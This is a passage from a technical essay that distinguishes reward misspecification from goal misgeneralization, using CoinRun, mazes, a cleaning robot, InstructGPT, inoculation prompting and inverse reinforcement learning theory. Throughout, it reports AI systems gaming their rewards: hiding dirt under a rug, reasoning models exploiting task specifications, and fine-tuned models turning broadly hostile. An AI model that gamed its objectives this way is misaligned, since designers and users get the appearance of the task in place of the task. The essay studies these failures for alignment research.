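where "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 otherwise, and it looks for weights that reproduce her choices. On two occasions, Alice took a non-stop night flight over two alternatives that each had a stop. After simplification, her choices require only that

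$$3\theta_c \ge \theta_s, \qquad \theta_n \ge \theta_c + \theta_s, \qquad \theta_c + \theta_n \ge \theta_s.$$

Alice's true weights, $(-1, -5, -3)$, meet these conditions. She dislikes high prices, stops and night flights. The weights $(1, -5, 2)$ also meet them, but they describe someone who likes expensive night flights. Suppose the assistant then has to choose between two non-stop flights, one by day at a price of 4 and one by night at a price of 8. The true weights give scores of $-4$ and $-11$, while the other weights give 4 and 10. An assistant that learned the other weights would book the night flight, which is the wrong one for Alice. All of Alice's feedback was correct and the assistant could represent her true weights, so neither of the other two diagnoses applies.

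### When the reward itself is wrong

The usual contrasting example is the boat-racing game Coast Runners. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly, but they also rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the track. As Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues explain in *Specification gaming* (2020), the extra reward changed the optimal policy, and the boat went round in circles hitting the same blocks. It was rewarded for this during training, so the failure did not require a distribution shift.

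*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) presents a small case where both the intended objective and the rewarded one can be measured exactly. A cleaning robot moves around a 5-by-5 grid with four dirty squares. The designer wants the dirt taken to a bin, but the reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the squares that do not look dirty, so covering dirt with a rug also earns reward. After 500 episodes of training on this reward, the robot scored 23 out of a possible 24 and had delivered no dirt to the bin.

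Osei also compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. The one that always covered the dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor, and the one that always took it to the bin averaged 23.9. No new layout would help the robot's designer distinguish covering dirt from removing it, because the sensor gives the same reading for a rug and a clean floor in all of them. This makes the case different from the underspecification in CoinRun, despite the nearly equal scores. CoinRun's reward function rewards the agent for reaching the coin wherever it is, so a level with the coin elsewhere is enough to separate the coin from the end of the level.

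Osei therefore changed the reward, adding a penalty for covering dirt and for still carrying dirt when the episode ended. The retrained robot stopped covering dirt and delivered two of the four units. It also learned from demonstrations of actual cleaning, which made up half of each training batch, so the penalty may not explain the whole improvement. Both robots trained on a single fixed layout.

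The effect of better optimization also helps distinguish a wrong reward from a goal left open by training. Krakovna and colleagues warn that correct specification matters more as learning algorithms improve, because a very good algorithm may find an intricate unwanted solution that a weaker one would miss. By contrast, longer training gradually reduced goal misgeneralization in the dish maze, where the reward was correct and a few levels separated it from the proxy. If no training level separates the two goals, as in CoinRun, better optimization does not favor either one.

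### Do the training levels belong to the specification?

Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" to include the choice of training environment as well as the reward. In this sense, always placing a coin at the end of the level is a specification error. *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* goes further, claiming that if training optimizes successfully, any failure to generalize from training to deployment is an outer alignment failure.

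This is reasonable as a claim about responsibility, since the designers chose the levels. But it doesn't make the reward wrong, and it gives two different fixes the same name. The essay *My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation* suggests that a better CoinRun reward would give more reward for reaching the coin quickly. This would probably not have helped. Discounting already favoured speed, and when the coin is at the end of the level, the fastest route to the coin is also the fastest route to the end. Any reward based on behaviour in those levels would be the same for an agent that seeks the coin and one that seeks the end, because both behave the same way there.

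The essay's other suggestion for CoinRun, making the coin more prominent in what the agent sees, is more likely to work because it would change the inductive bias, as the extra input layers for the dish did in the dish maze. The essay is also right that several causes can combine. In its hide-and-seek example, one team won by exploiting a glitch, and one could blame both the faulty physics and the reward for winning.

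The broad usage has a drawback, though. Shah and colleagues note that many features of the world stay fixed throughout any training. They imagine a scheduling assistant, trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, that keeps booking restaurant tables for a user who now wants video calls. If leaving a pandemic out of the training data is a specification error, then no specification is ever correct, and the term no longer distinguishes Coast Runners from CoinRun. A specification that leaves the goal open is also underspecified in the ordinary sense, so this objection is more about the label than the diagnosis. *on the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* recommends settling such disputes by stating how much of the responsibility lies with the reward function and how much with the training process.

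### Rewards for situations that never came up

Using the original reward function to score an agent's behaviour after the shift raises a more serious difficulty. *Outer vs inner misalignment* starts with this test but points out that after a large shift there may be many reasonable ways to extend the original reward to the new situation, which blurs the line between reward misspecification and goal misgeneralization.

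CoinRun avoids this problem because its program computes a reward wherever the coin is. When people give the reward, there may be no fact about what the reward would be in a new situation. Shah and colleagues imagine a programming assistant that is rewarded when people approve its code, and that later bribes them to approve code regardless of its contents. Two descriptions of the reward fit the assistant's training history. If the reward was "a person clicked the approve button", the bribed approvals score well and the reward was wrong. If it was "a person judged the code useful", they score badly and the goal misgeneralized.

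Whichever description we choose, a reward that nobody gave during training cannot have affected the network's weights. This includes CoinRun, where the same network could pass or fail depending on which goal the designers had in mind. Scoring behaviour after the shift shows whether the agent meets the design objective, but not what caused its goal.

*Outer vs inner misalignment* offers another approach, asking how much the training rewards would have to change to prevent the bad behaviour. In Coast Runners, removing the reward for green blocks would take away the incentive to circle. In the original CoinRun, changing the rewards would not separate the coin from the end of the level unless the levels changed too. A designer can often start with a simpler check of whether any reward given in training favoured behaviour that nobody wanted. This does not require guessing about unseen situations,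 though human judges may still disagree about what they wanted.

### The word "misgeneralization"

Some critics accept that these failures are real but object to the name "misgeneralization" because it suggests that the training data have one natural, correct extension, which the learner missed. They also think it covers two different problems. A learner might pursue a concept close to the intended one that differs from it in unusual cases. Or it might have a mixture of goals that happened to balance out in training, without ever pursuing the intended concept. They argue that a learner with such a mixture had no concept to misgeneralize. Their analogy is human evolution, which selected for reproductive success. People who use contraception never had the goal of having as many descendants as possible, so they are not misapplying it.

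Defenders answer that programmers often say their software did "the wrong thing", meaning wrong by the plan they had in mind. The definition of goal misgeneralization likewise compares the agent's behaviour with what the designer intended. In this sense, "misgeneralization" doesn't require the data to have a natural extension, and the critics' point that none exists is close to the claim of underspecification. The critics' distinction is still useful, because the maze network that was drawn to both the cheese and the corner looks like it has a mixture of goals, whereas a CoinRun agent that ignores the coin looks more like it is pursuing a single proxy.

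### Failures despite some evidence

Underspecification seems a poor description when training contained evidence against the proxy, as it did in Monster Gridworld, Keys and Chests, and the mazes where the cheese's position varied within a region near the corner.

This objection rules out the claim that the agents had no information to go on. It doesn't show that the reward was wrong, because all three games rewarded exactly what the designers wanted. As with rare distinguishing levels, the agents had evidence but too little incentive to act on it.

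The table applies these distinctions to the games. Its second column asks whether training rewarded behaviour the designers did not want.

| Case | Unwanted behaviour rewarded in training? | Did training separate the goals? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, coin at the end | No | No | Underspecification |
| Maze, cheese in the corner | No | No | Underspecification |
| Maze, yellow line | No | No | Underspecification |
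| Partner-following agent | No | Hardly ever | Underspecification |
| Keys and Chests | No | Weakly | Underspecification in practice |
| Monster Gridworld | No | Weakly | Underspecification in practice |
| Tree Gridworld | Only in the short run | Not until the trees ran out | Underspecification, but disputable |
| Coast Runners | Yes | Yes, and the reward favoured the wrong one | Reward misspecification |
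| Cleaning robot | Yes | No, and no layout could | Reward misspecification |

Tree Gridworld is the hardest case to classify. Cutting the last tree earned the agent a point immediately but lost it far more later. *My preferred framings* reaches no firm conclusion about the root cause, because neither the reward nor the environment seems faulty and the agent eventually learns to cut sustainably.

### Language models and human feedback

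Language models are harder to classify because people, or models trained on people's judgements, often supply the feedback. One of Shah and colleagues' examples avoids this complication because it involves no reward. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as $x + y - 3$ by first asking the user for the unknown values. Every dialogue had two unknowns. Gopher handled one or three unknowns well, but when there were none it asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?"

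The ten dialogues in the prompt fit both the intended goal and "ask at least one question first". The written instructions were to give the answer once all the values were known, which did separate the two. No reward was involved, so this is a case where the examples left the goal open, although a reader of the whole prompt could have worked out what to do.

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early language model, on people's comparisons of its answers, aiming to make it helpful, truthful and harmless. Yet it gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery store. The diagnosis depends on missing information. Shah and colleagues first suggest that the training contained few harmful questions, so "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as "give an informative answer unless the question is harmful". If so, this was goal misgeneralization.

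But during training, OpenAI had told the raters comparing answers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. So they might have preferred the shoplifting advice, in which case the feedback itself was wrong. One of InstructGPT's makers told Shah and colleagues that the rewards for such answers were probably quite noisy, with some raters preferring the harmful answer and others not. Shah and colleagues leave the case undecided. Counting how often raters saw such questions, and how often they chose the harmful answer, would largely settle it.

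Both diagnoses can also be true when the reward is learned. Designers often train a reward model to predict human judgements, then train the agent on its predictions. Krakovna and colleagues note that the reward model may be wrong because it generalizes poorly. The human judgements might all be correct but fit several reward models, as Alice's bookings did. If training produces a bad one, the agent receives a wrong reward, so its failure is reward misspecification caused by the reward model's underspecification.

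A similar question arises for newer reasoning models, which learn by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of open-source models for specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a task while failing its purpose. It found that reasoning training raised the rate of specification gaming by 32% to 170%. Telling a model not to exploit specific features of its environment reduced the rate substantially, but not to zero.

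The tests used tasks with exploitable specifications, so the gaming depended on a faulty specification. The increase after reasoning training is harder to attribute because it is compatible with two explanations. Training may have rewarded similar exploits, in which case the reward was wrong. Or it may have rewarded only honest solutions and left open how the model should act when there is an easier way to score.

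### The same answers with different instructions

Experiments on "inoculation prompting" distinguish between what the training answers teach a model and how broadly the model applies it. They use supervised fine-tuning, which trains an already trained language model further by having it imitate given answers, so they are only an analogy for reinforcement learning on a faulty reward. The experimenters leave the answers unchanged but add to each training question an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour, then test the model without that instruction.

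Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried this in four settings. Two of them used training answers that were themselves bad. In one, the model Qwen-2-7B learned from programming solutions that passed the one test shown in the question but did not solve the problem. In the other, it learned from forum replies selected for being both persuasive and toxic. These answers correspond to a wrong reward, because a model that imitates them perfectly does what nobody wants.

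In the other two settings, the training answers were acceptable but left the goal open. Llama 3 8B learned to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4 on a selection in which every review that mentioned ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4 and every other review had a rating of 2 or less. The ratings were genuine, much as the coin in CoinRun really was at the end of the level. Gemma 2B learned to solve arithmetic problems for users who had always proposed the right solution, so agreeing with the user and checking the user's work gave the same verdict. The researchers tested Llama on reviews with the pattern reversed and Gemma on users who were wrong.

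With suitable wording, inoculation reduced the unwanted behaviour in all four settings. For the restaurant reviews, the best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading pattern, averaged over at least ten training runs. In the programming setting, two of the four instructions produced models that solved more problems than the model had before fine-tuning, even though every training solution was bad. The method can be sensitive to small changes in wording. In the arithmetic setting, one instruction told the model to behave as if the user's solution was correct, and changing its first word from "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective.

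The added instruction doesn't remove the ambiguity. It was present in every training question, so a model that learned to write bad solutions whether or not anyone asked for them would have fitted the training equally well. Unrelated instructions, such as one about avoiding a particular programming language, were also present in training and absent from the test, yet they worked much worse. The model's existing understanding of the instruction must therefore have influenced how it generalized, which is an effect of inductive bias.

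Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in another paper, *Inoculation Prompting*. They taught a model an invented association, that "Alice" answers in capital letters and "Bob" answers in Spanish. Instructions that relied on the association worked as inoculation only after the model had learned it. In a simpler experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capitals. When the training instruction said "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often still in capitals.

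They also studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave much more broadly, for example by promoting anti-human views. They produced it by training models on insecure code, on answers that game a task's scoring, and on odd but harmless tastes, such as out-of-tune recorder solos. Matching control data did not have this effect. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced the broad misbehaviour in all three cases, although the models still learned the narrow behaviour and showed it without the instruction.

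The insecure code data contained bad examples of how to write programs, and the model learned to write insecure code from them. No training example showed hostility towards people, so training left that behaviour open, and the model generalized to hostility. The harmless tastes are the clearest case, because none of those answers was objectionable and the model still became somewhat misaligned. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model infers malicious intent from the data and changes its general character to match. An instruction that already accounts for the intent reduces the pressure to change.

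The improvement also depends on how researchers test the model. Tan and colleagues found that an inoculated model could still misbehave broadly when given a test instruction such as "You write insecure code", which they had never used in training and which does not call for anything hostile. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) similarly reports that GPT-4.1 models inoculated against insecure code remained misaligned under various system prompts, including a benign one. Good answers under standard testing were therefore compatible with more than one way of behaving elsewhere, as was a good score on the original CoinRun levels.

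## What an agent's behaviour can reveal about its goal

Someone who watches a trained agent only on familiar levels can't tell which goal it learned, because its behaviour there fits more than one, much as the rewards did in training. Inverse reinforcement learning, the general study of this problem, looks for the reward that would explain observed behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses a reward to produce behaviour. Ng and Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), hoping to teach machines skills from demonstrations and to find out what reward a natural system is maximizing.

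In the simplest version, the observer knows exactly how the environment works and sees the complete policy of an agent that acts optimally. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's theorem about which rewards then fit. Let $R$ list the reward for arriving in each state. Let $P_a$ be the table of probabilities of moving from any state to any other when the agent takes action $a$, and let $P_\pi$ be the same table when it follows its policy $\pi$. The policy is optimal exactly when

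$$(P_\pi - P_a)\,(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \;\ge\; 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

The product $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ gives the value of each state, which is the reward for arriving there plus the discounted rewards that follow. The condition therefore requires the expected value of the next state to be at least as high under the agent's action as under any other action. Each inequality rules out some reward functions, but usually many remain. A reward of zero everywhere always remains, because it makes every policy optimal.

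Many different rewards can make the same observed policy optimal, a problem Ng and Russell call degeneracy. They suggest choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, but they present this only as a natural heuristic.

### Different units and different goals

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Multiplying every reward by a positive number only changes the units, and adding the same constant to every state's reward gives the agent the same bonus whatever it does. Rewards of $(1, 2, 3, 4)$ and $(0, 1/3, 2/3, 1)$ for four states therefore produce the same optimal behaviour in every possible environment. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability, and they include the all-zero reward in it. No experiment can remove this ambiguity, but except in the all-zero case, the rewards represent the same incentives.

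A constant added to the reward has to apply at every step forever to leave the optimal behaviour unchanged, as it does in Amin and Singh's setting. In a game that ends when the agent touches the coin, an extra point per step would reward the agent for delaying.

Experimental unidentifiability occurs when two rewards both fit the behaviour an observer has seen but would lead to different behaviour in some other environment. The observer can then learn more by changing the environment, as a psychologist might move a mouse to a new maze.

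A small example shows how much one such change can reveal. An agent starts in the middle of a five-cell corridor, and the episode ends when it reaches either end. The agent's own reward, which the observer doesn't know, is $a$ for the coin plus $b$ for the right-hand end, where $a$ and $b$ are non-negative and $a + b = 10$. A pure coin seeker has $a = 10$, and a pure end seeker has $a = 0$.

When the coin is at the right-hand end, as in the original CoinRun, going right earns $a + b = 10$ and going left earns nothing, however the 10 is split between $a$ and $b$. A policy that reaches the right-hand end 70% of the time earns 7 on average under every split. The agent's behaviour in this corridor, including its mistakes, therefore reveals nothing about $a$.

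With the coin at the left-hand end, going left earns $a$ and going right earns $10 - a$. Both ends are two steps away, so discounting affects them equally. An observer who sees the agent go left learns only that $a$ is at least 5 (at exactly 5, the agent could go either way). The agent may care only about the coin, or it may care about the coin just slightly more than about reaching the right-hand end.

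Langosco and colleagues connect experimental unidentifiability to their own agents, writing that it can lead to goal misgeneralization when an agent doesn't meet situations that separate its goal from the intended one until test time. The corridor isolates this problem because fixing $a + b$ at 10 removes the ambiguity about units and excludes the all-zero reward. Moving the coin in CoinRun is an experiment in Amin and Singh's sense.

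The match is close but not exact. An agent in training both chooses its moves and receives the reward, so its evidence differs from the observer's. Amin and Singh also keep the set of states fixed and vary only how actions lead from one state to another. In a game with pixel observations, a screen with the coin on the left is a new state, and watching the agent on old screens doesn't constrain its reward there. The corridor example avoids this problem by treating the agent's reward as the sum of two parts, one for the coin and one for the end, whose values stay the same when the coin moves. A network need not have such a reward. If the maze network drawn to both the cheese and the corner responds to straight-line distance, no fixed pair of values for the cheese and the corner will reproduce all its choices.

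### Narrowing the range with more environments

If the observer can design the environment freely, a few experiments go a long way. Suppose the left-hand path leads to the coin only with probability $p$ and otherwise to nothing, and the agent knows this. It goes left if $pa \ge 10 - a$, which means

$$a \ge \frac{10}{1+p}.$$

With $p = 1$, the threshold is 5, as before. If the agent went left in that first experiment, the observer can set $p = 1/3$, which moves the threshold to 7.5. The agent's next choice, left or right, then halves the remaining range for $a$. If the agent went right in the first experiment, the observer can make the right-hand path uncertain instead. Ten such experiments shrink the range from 10 to about 0.01.

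Amin and Singh prove a general version of this. An observer who can choose any transition probabilities for a fixed set of states and actions needs only a logarithmic number of experiments to recover the reward as fully as possible. When only certain environments are available, choosing the most informative one each time is within logarithmic factors of the best strategy. Someone testing a game-playing agent usually faces this restriction, because the game supports only some kinds of level.

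An agent whose choices vary can reveal more than one that always takes the best action. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) study agents that earn a bonus for keeping their choices varied, so they take better actions more often instead of always. If $T$ is the size of the bonus, the rewards that fit a policy in one environment have the form

$$r(s,a) = T\log \pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')\mid s,a],$$

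where $a$ is now an action, $s'$ is the next state and $v$ is the agent's value function. The observer sees $\pi$ but not $v$, and every choice of $v$ gives a reward that fits.

Two rewards that fit the same policy therefore differ, on average over next states, by a term of the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is any score attached to states. Adding such a term is called potential shaping. Over a whole episode the additions nearly all cancel:

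$$\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0),$$

provided that $\Phi$ is bounded and is zero once an episode has ended. Every policy loses the same amount from a given start, so the best policy stays the best. An observer can't tell an agent that values only the coin from one that also gains a little for each step towards the coin and loses it again for each step back. This doesn't matter for predicting behaviour unless the discount factor changes.

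Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can recover the reward, up to a constant, from the agent's behaviour under two different discount factors or in two sufficiently different environments. Shaping helps explain the first result. Shaping terms built to cancel at $\gamma = 0.9$ no longer cancel at $\gamma = 0.5$, so a shaped reward that produced the same behaviour as the true one at the first discount factor would usually produce different behaviour at the second. Environments can vary without being "sufficiently different" for the second result. CoinRun's training levels differ in their pits, enemies and platforms, but observing the agent in any number of them would not determine the split between $a$ and $b$.

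How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants to do. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the set of rewards that fit the evidence the feasible set. They recommend the choice with the smallest worst-case loss over this set, and they use that loss to measure how uninformative the evidence is for the purpose at hand. After the agent has gone left for a guaranteed coin, the feasible set runs from $a = 5$ to $a = 10$. By this criterion, the best estimate of $a$ is 7.5, which is off by at most 2.5. The observer can also predict that the agent will go left again in an identical corridor, except in the case of an exact tie at $a = 5$. But if $p = 1/3$, an agent with $a = 6$ would go right and one with $a = 9$ would go left, so the observer can't predict the agent's move from the same evidence.

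Ng and Russell's heuristic would pick $a = 10$ here, since that gives the widest margin between going left and going right, but the observations don't favour 10 over 6. With the coin at the right-hand end, the margin is 10 for every split, so the heuristic can't distinguish between them.

### When the observer doesn't know how well the agent plans

So far the observer has known how the agent turns a reward into behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli's list of kinds of evidence shows how much depends on this, because the same demonstration gives different feasible sets under different assumptions about the demonstrator. Suppose that the agent may fall short of the best return by up to $t$. Going left for the coin then shows only that

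$$a \ge \frac{10 - t}{2}.$$

With $t = 2$, the agent may value the end more than the coin. With $t = 10$, its move reveals nothing.

Random choices raise the same problem. Suppose the agent goes left with probability

$$\frac{e^{a/T}}{e^{a/T}+e^{b/T}},$$

and the observer sees it go left 73% of the time. If the observer knows that $T = 2$, this fixes the split at $a = 6$ and $b = 4$, which is far more precise than anything a single choice by an optimal agent could reveal. If $T$ is unknown, a pure coin seeker with $a = 10$ and $T = 10$ fits just as well. So does an agent with $a = 4$ and $T = -2$, which values the end more and tends to choose the worse option.

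Further experiments could distinguish these three if $T$ stayed the same throughout. No experiment can distinguish an agent that maximizes a reward from one that minimizes the negative of that reward, because the two make the same choice in every environment. The observer has to rule one of them out by assumption, which in the corridor is that neither $a$ nor $b$ is negative.

A milder form of this problem affects how people describe game-playing agents, although the pure form sounds artificial. Someone could say that a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin is seeking it but is bad at getting it. We reject that description because the agent skilfully avoids the obstacles in the level, and we assume that an agent with those skills could also reach a coin it was pursuing. A formal definition of goal misgeneralization therefore has to include a definition of this competence.

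### Formal definitions of goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues base their definition on a distinction that Orseau, McGill and Legg drew in 2018 between agents and devices. An agent is a policy that acts as if it is pursuing some reward. A device follows a fixed rule from observations to moves. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, the record of what a policy did in an episode. The probability of the trajectory under each description is an average over all the candidates:

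$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d),$$

where the weights $\eta$ give the prior probability of each reward $R$ and each device $d$. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if its reward after the shift is low and, on average over its trajectories there, $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$.

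The test used a 20-by-20 gridworld and trajectories generated by rule rather than by a trained network. Each candidate agent headed either for one particular square or for wherever the goal was, and made random moves at an unknown rate. The candidate devices could detect only the kind of square in front of them. In the table of results, a smaller negative logarithm means a more probable trajectory.

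| Trajectory | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, shortest route to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, shortest route to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Unfamiliar start, random moves unless it meets a memorized path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved, shortest route to the new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

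The calculation correctly identifies the policy that lost its competence. It gives the same probability, 0.9999, to the policy that goes to the wrong place and the one that goes to the right place, so only the test reward distinguishes them. It also doesn't show which goal a policy has when the evidence is ambiguous. With the goal in its usual place, each trajectory is as likely under "go to this square" as under "go to the goal", and Langosco and colleagues give the two equal prior weight.

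The result also depends on which candidate devices are considered. A device that sees only the square in front of it cannot walk to a chosen place from anywhere on the grid, so purposeful routes will look like the work of an agent. A richer class of devices, such as neural networks that see the whole grid, could produce the same routes. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to choose a useful prior over goals, that the calculations quickly become impractical in large environments, and that systems of several agents don't fit the scheme naturally.

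Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization in terms of capabilities, which lets them apply it outside reinforcement learning. A model is capable of a task in some setting if it would do the task well there after a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a small amount of further training, where "a little" is relative to learning the task from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does that task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, after a distribution shift, the model is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional, and "a little" and "well" both need a threshold.

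Whether a failure counts as goal misgeneralization can depend on whether the definition requires the model to be capable of the intended goal. When the experimenters made the coin invisible, the CoinRun agent still ran competently to the end of the level. If that counts as low reward from a goal-directed policy, it fits Langosco and colleagues' definition, but not Shah and colleagues', because no amount of tuning would teach an agent to find a coin it can't see. When the coin is visible, we could test whether the finished agent meets Shah and colleagues' definition by training it briefly on displaced coins and seeing whether it learns to collect them much faster than a new network does. The earlier experiments instead trained new agents with some displaced coins, which supports the weaker claim that the network can learn the task.

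Both definitions also need a standard for bad performance. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object that Langosco and colleagues define goal-directedness formally but leave "low reward" undefined. Shah and colleagues, they add, show a random policy's score in two examples but specify no reference value either. The choice of reference value matters most for partial failures. The Monster Gridworld agent that collected too many shields earned less than it could have, and whether its reward counts as low depends on the reference value.

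Comparing an agent with the best possible policy doesn't separate disappointing results from harmful ones, so Marklund and colleagues propose a baseline, $V^{\emptyset}$, the value that would result if nobody deployed the agent. By this standard, a CoinRun agent that misses the coin does no harm, because it earns no reward, just as there would be none without it. The partner-following agent does harm when it follows a bad partner into repeated penalties, because it would have scored better by standing still.

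For degrees of harm, they add an orthogonal value, $V^{\perp}$, which is the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. Performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic if

$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\emptyset},$$

with $\eta$ between 0 and 1. At $\eta = 1$, the agent has in effect undone everything that people had built up, like replacing a carefully planned city in the game Minecraft with random blocks. This scale is harder to apply to CoinRun, where nobody has built anything that the agent could undo.

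### When the observer doesn't know the agent's beliefs

In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer usually assumes that the agent's beliefs about its environment are correct and tries to infer its goal. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) instead assume that the observer can see what the agent is trying to maximize, and ask how well its past behaviour predicts its choices in a new environment.

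The main result depends on several assumptions. The agent acts as if it has a world model, a set of causal mechanisms that link its decisions to their outcomes, and it makes the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. The utility, $Y$, lies between 0 and 1. The agent is "grounded", meaning its model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the training environment. The observer also has data on the results of every decision, as might happen if the agent explored before settling on a policy.

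Even under these generous assumptions, the agent can be unpredictable. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, $d = 0$ and $d = 1$. A patient's outcome also depends on blood pressure, $Z$, and on a hidden factor that takes five equally likely values. Suppose the AI has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes $Z$ at 1. The table shows this case under two world models the AI might have.

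| Hidden factor | Usual $Z$ | Usual outcome with $d=0$, $d=1$ | Outcome with $Z$ fixed at 1, model A | Outcome with $Z$ fixed at 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Both models predict the same results for patients without the second drug, so both fit everything the observer has seen. Their predictions also match for patients whose $Z$ was 1 anyway. They differ only for the other three types, since nobody has seen what happens to those patients when $Z$ is 1. For patients on the second drug, an AI would choose $d = 1$ with model A and $d = 0$ with model B.

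Theorem 1 gives the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a decision $d^*$ after an intervention that sets $Z$ to some value $z$. The agent may also see further information $c$ about the case. In the data on a decision $d$, let $q_d$ be the share of cases with both $c$ and $z$, $u_d$ the average utility in those cases, and $m_d$ the share of cases without $z$. The observer can rule out $d^*$ exactly when some other decision $d$ satisfies

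$$\frac{q_d\,u_d}{q_d+m_d} \;>\; \frac{q_{d^*}u_{d^*}+m_{d^*}}{q_{d^*}+m_{d^*}}.$$

The left side is the lowest utility $d$ could have after the intervention, if every unseen case turns out badly. The right side is the highest $d^*$ could have, if every unseen case turns out well. When no $d$ meets the condition, some world model that fits all the data makes $d^*$ at least as good as the alternatives.

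Let $P_d$ stand for probabilities in the data on decision $d$. With no further information and a utility of either 0 or 1, the condition becomes

$$P_d(z, Y=1) + P_{d^*}(z, Y=0) > 1.$$

In the medical example, the sum is $0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6$ for ruling out treatment 0 and $0.2 + 0 = 0.2$ for ruling out treatment 1. The observer can rule out neither treatment, but the data still limit how much better the AI could think one is than the other. Treatment 0 can beat treatment 1 by at most 0.4, its advantage in model B.

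Neither term in the sum can exceed the probability of $z$ in the data. If decisions don't affect $Z$, the observer can therefore rule something out only when $z$ held in more than half of the cases. This threshold looks far too strict for CoinRun, where displacing the coin in 2% of training levels made agents much less likely to run past it. The theorem sets a higher threshold because it allows for hidden differences between the patients who already had $Z = 1$ and the rest. CoinRun's modified generator chose at random which levels had a displaced coin, so those levels were otherwise like the others and fairly represent what happens when the coin moves. Bellot and colleagues show that assumptions of this kind narrow the bounds. If no coins are displaced, there are no such levels to learn from, and the sum is zero.

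Data from several environments also narrow the bounds. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns only that something about $Z$ has changed, and not how, no data from the original environment can rule out any decision.

The main theorem concerns an agent with a known goal and unknown beliefs, while the agents in the maze and coin experiments may have the wrong goal. Behaviour in training can't distinguish a wrong goal from a wrong belief. An agent that wants to reach the end of the level would play the original CoinRun the same way as an agent that wants the coin but believes coins are always at the end.

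Bellot and colleagues briefly consider an agent that pursues an unseen proxy, $Y^*$, instead of the utility that the observer can measure. If nothing connects the two, the observer can predict nothing. Suppose instead that whenever $Y = 1$, the proxy is also 1 with probability at least $\rho$. The agent's estimate of how much better treatment $d$ is than the alternative is then at least

$$\rho\,P_d(z, Y=1) - 1.$$

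With $\rho = 0.9$, this gives $-0.64$ for treatment 1 and $-0.82$ for treatment 0, compared with $-0.4$ and $-0.8$ when the AI pursues $Y$ itself. In the original CoinRun, the proxy matched the reward perfectly in training, so $\rho = 1$, but the coin was never moved, so $P_d(z, Y=1) = 0$. The bound is then $-1$, the lowest possible value, so even a perfect match in training gives no information about what the agent will do when the coin is moved.

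## What a learner could do when several goals fit

An agent in training has better evidence about the reward than someone who only watches the agent, because it receives the payoffs. In the corridor example, the coin was worth $a$ and the right-hand end $b$, with $a + b = 10$. An observer who sees an agent go left to a displaced coin learns only that $a$ is at least 5. A learner that goes left collects $a$, so if it gets 10 points, it can work out that the coin is worth 10 and the end is worth 0.

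The same reasoning works with more features. Suppose the reward for an episode is a weighted sum of $k$ features of the place where the agent finished:

$$r = w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2 + \dots + w_k\phi_k.$$

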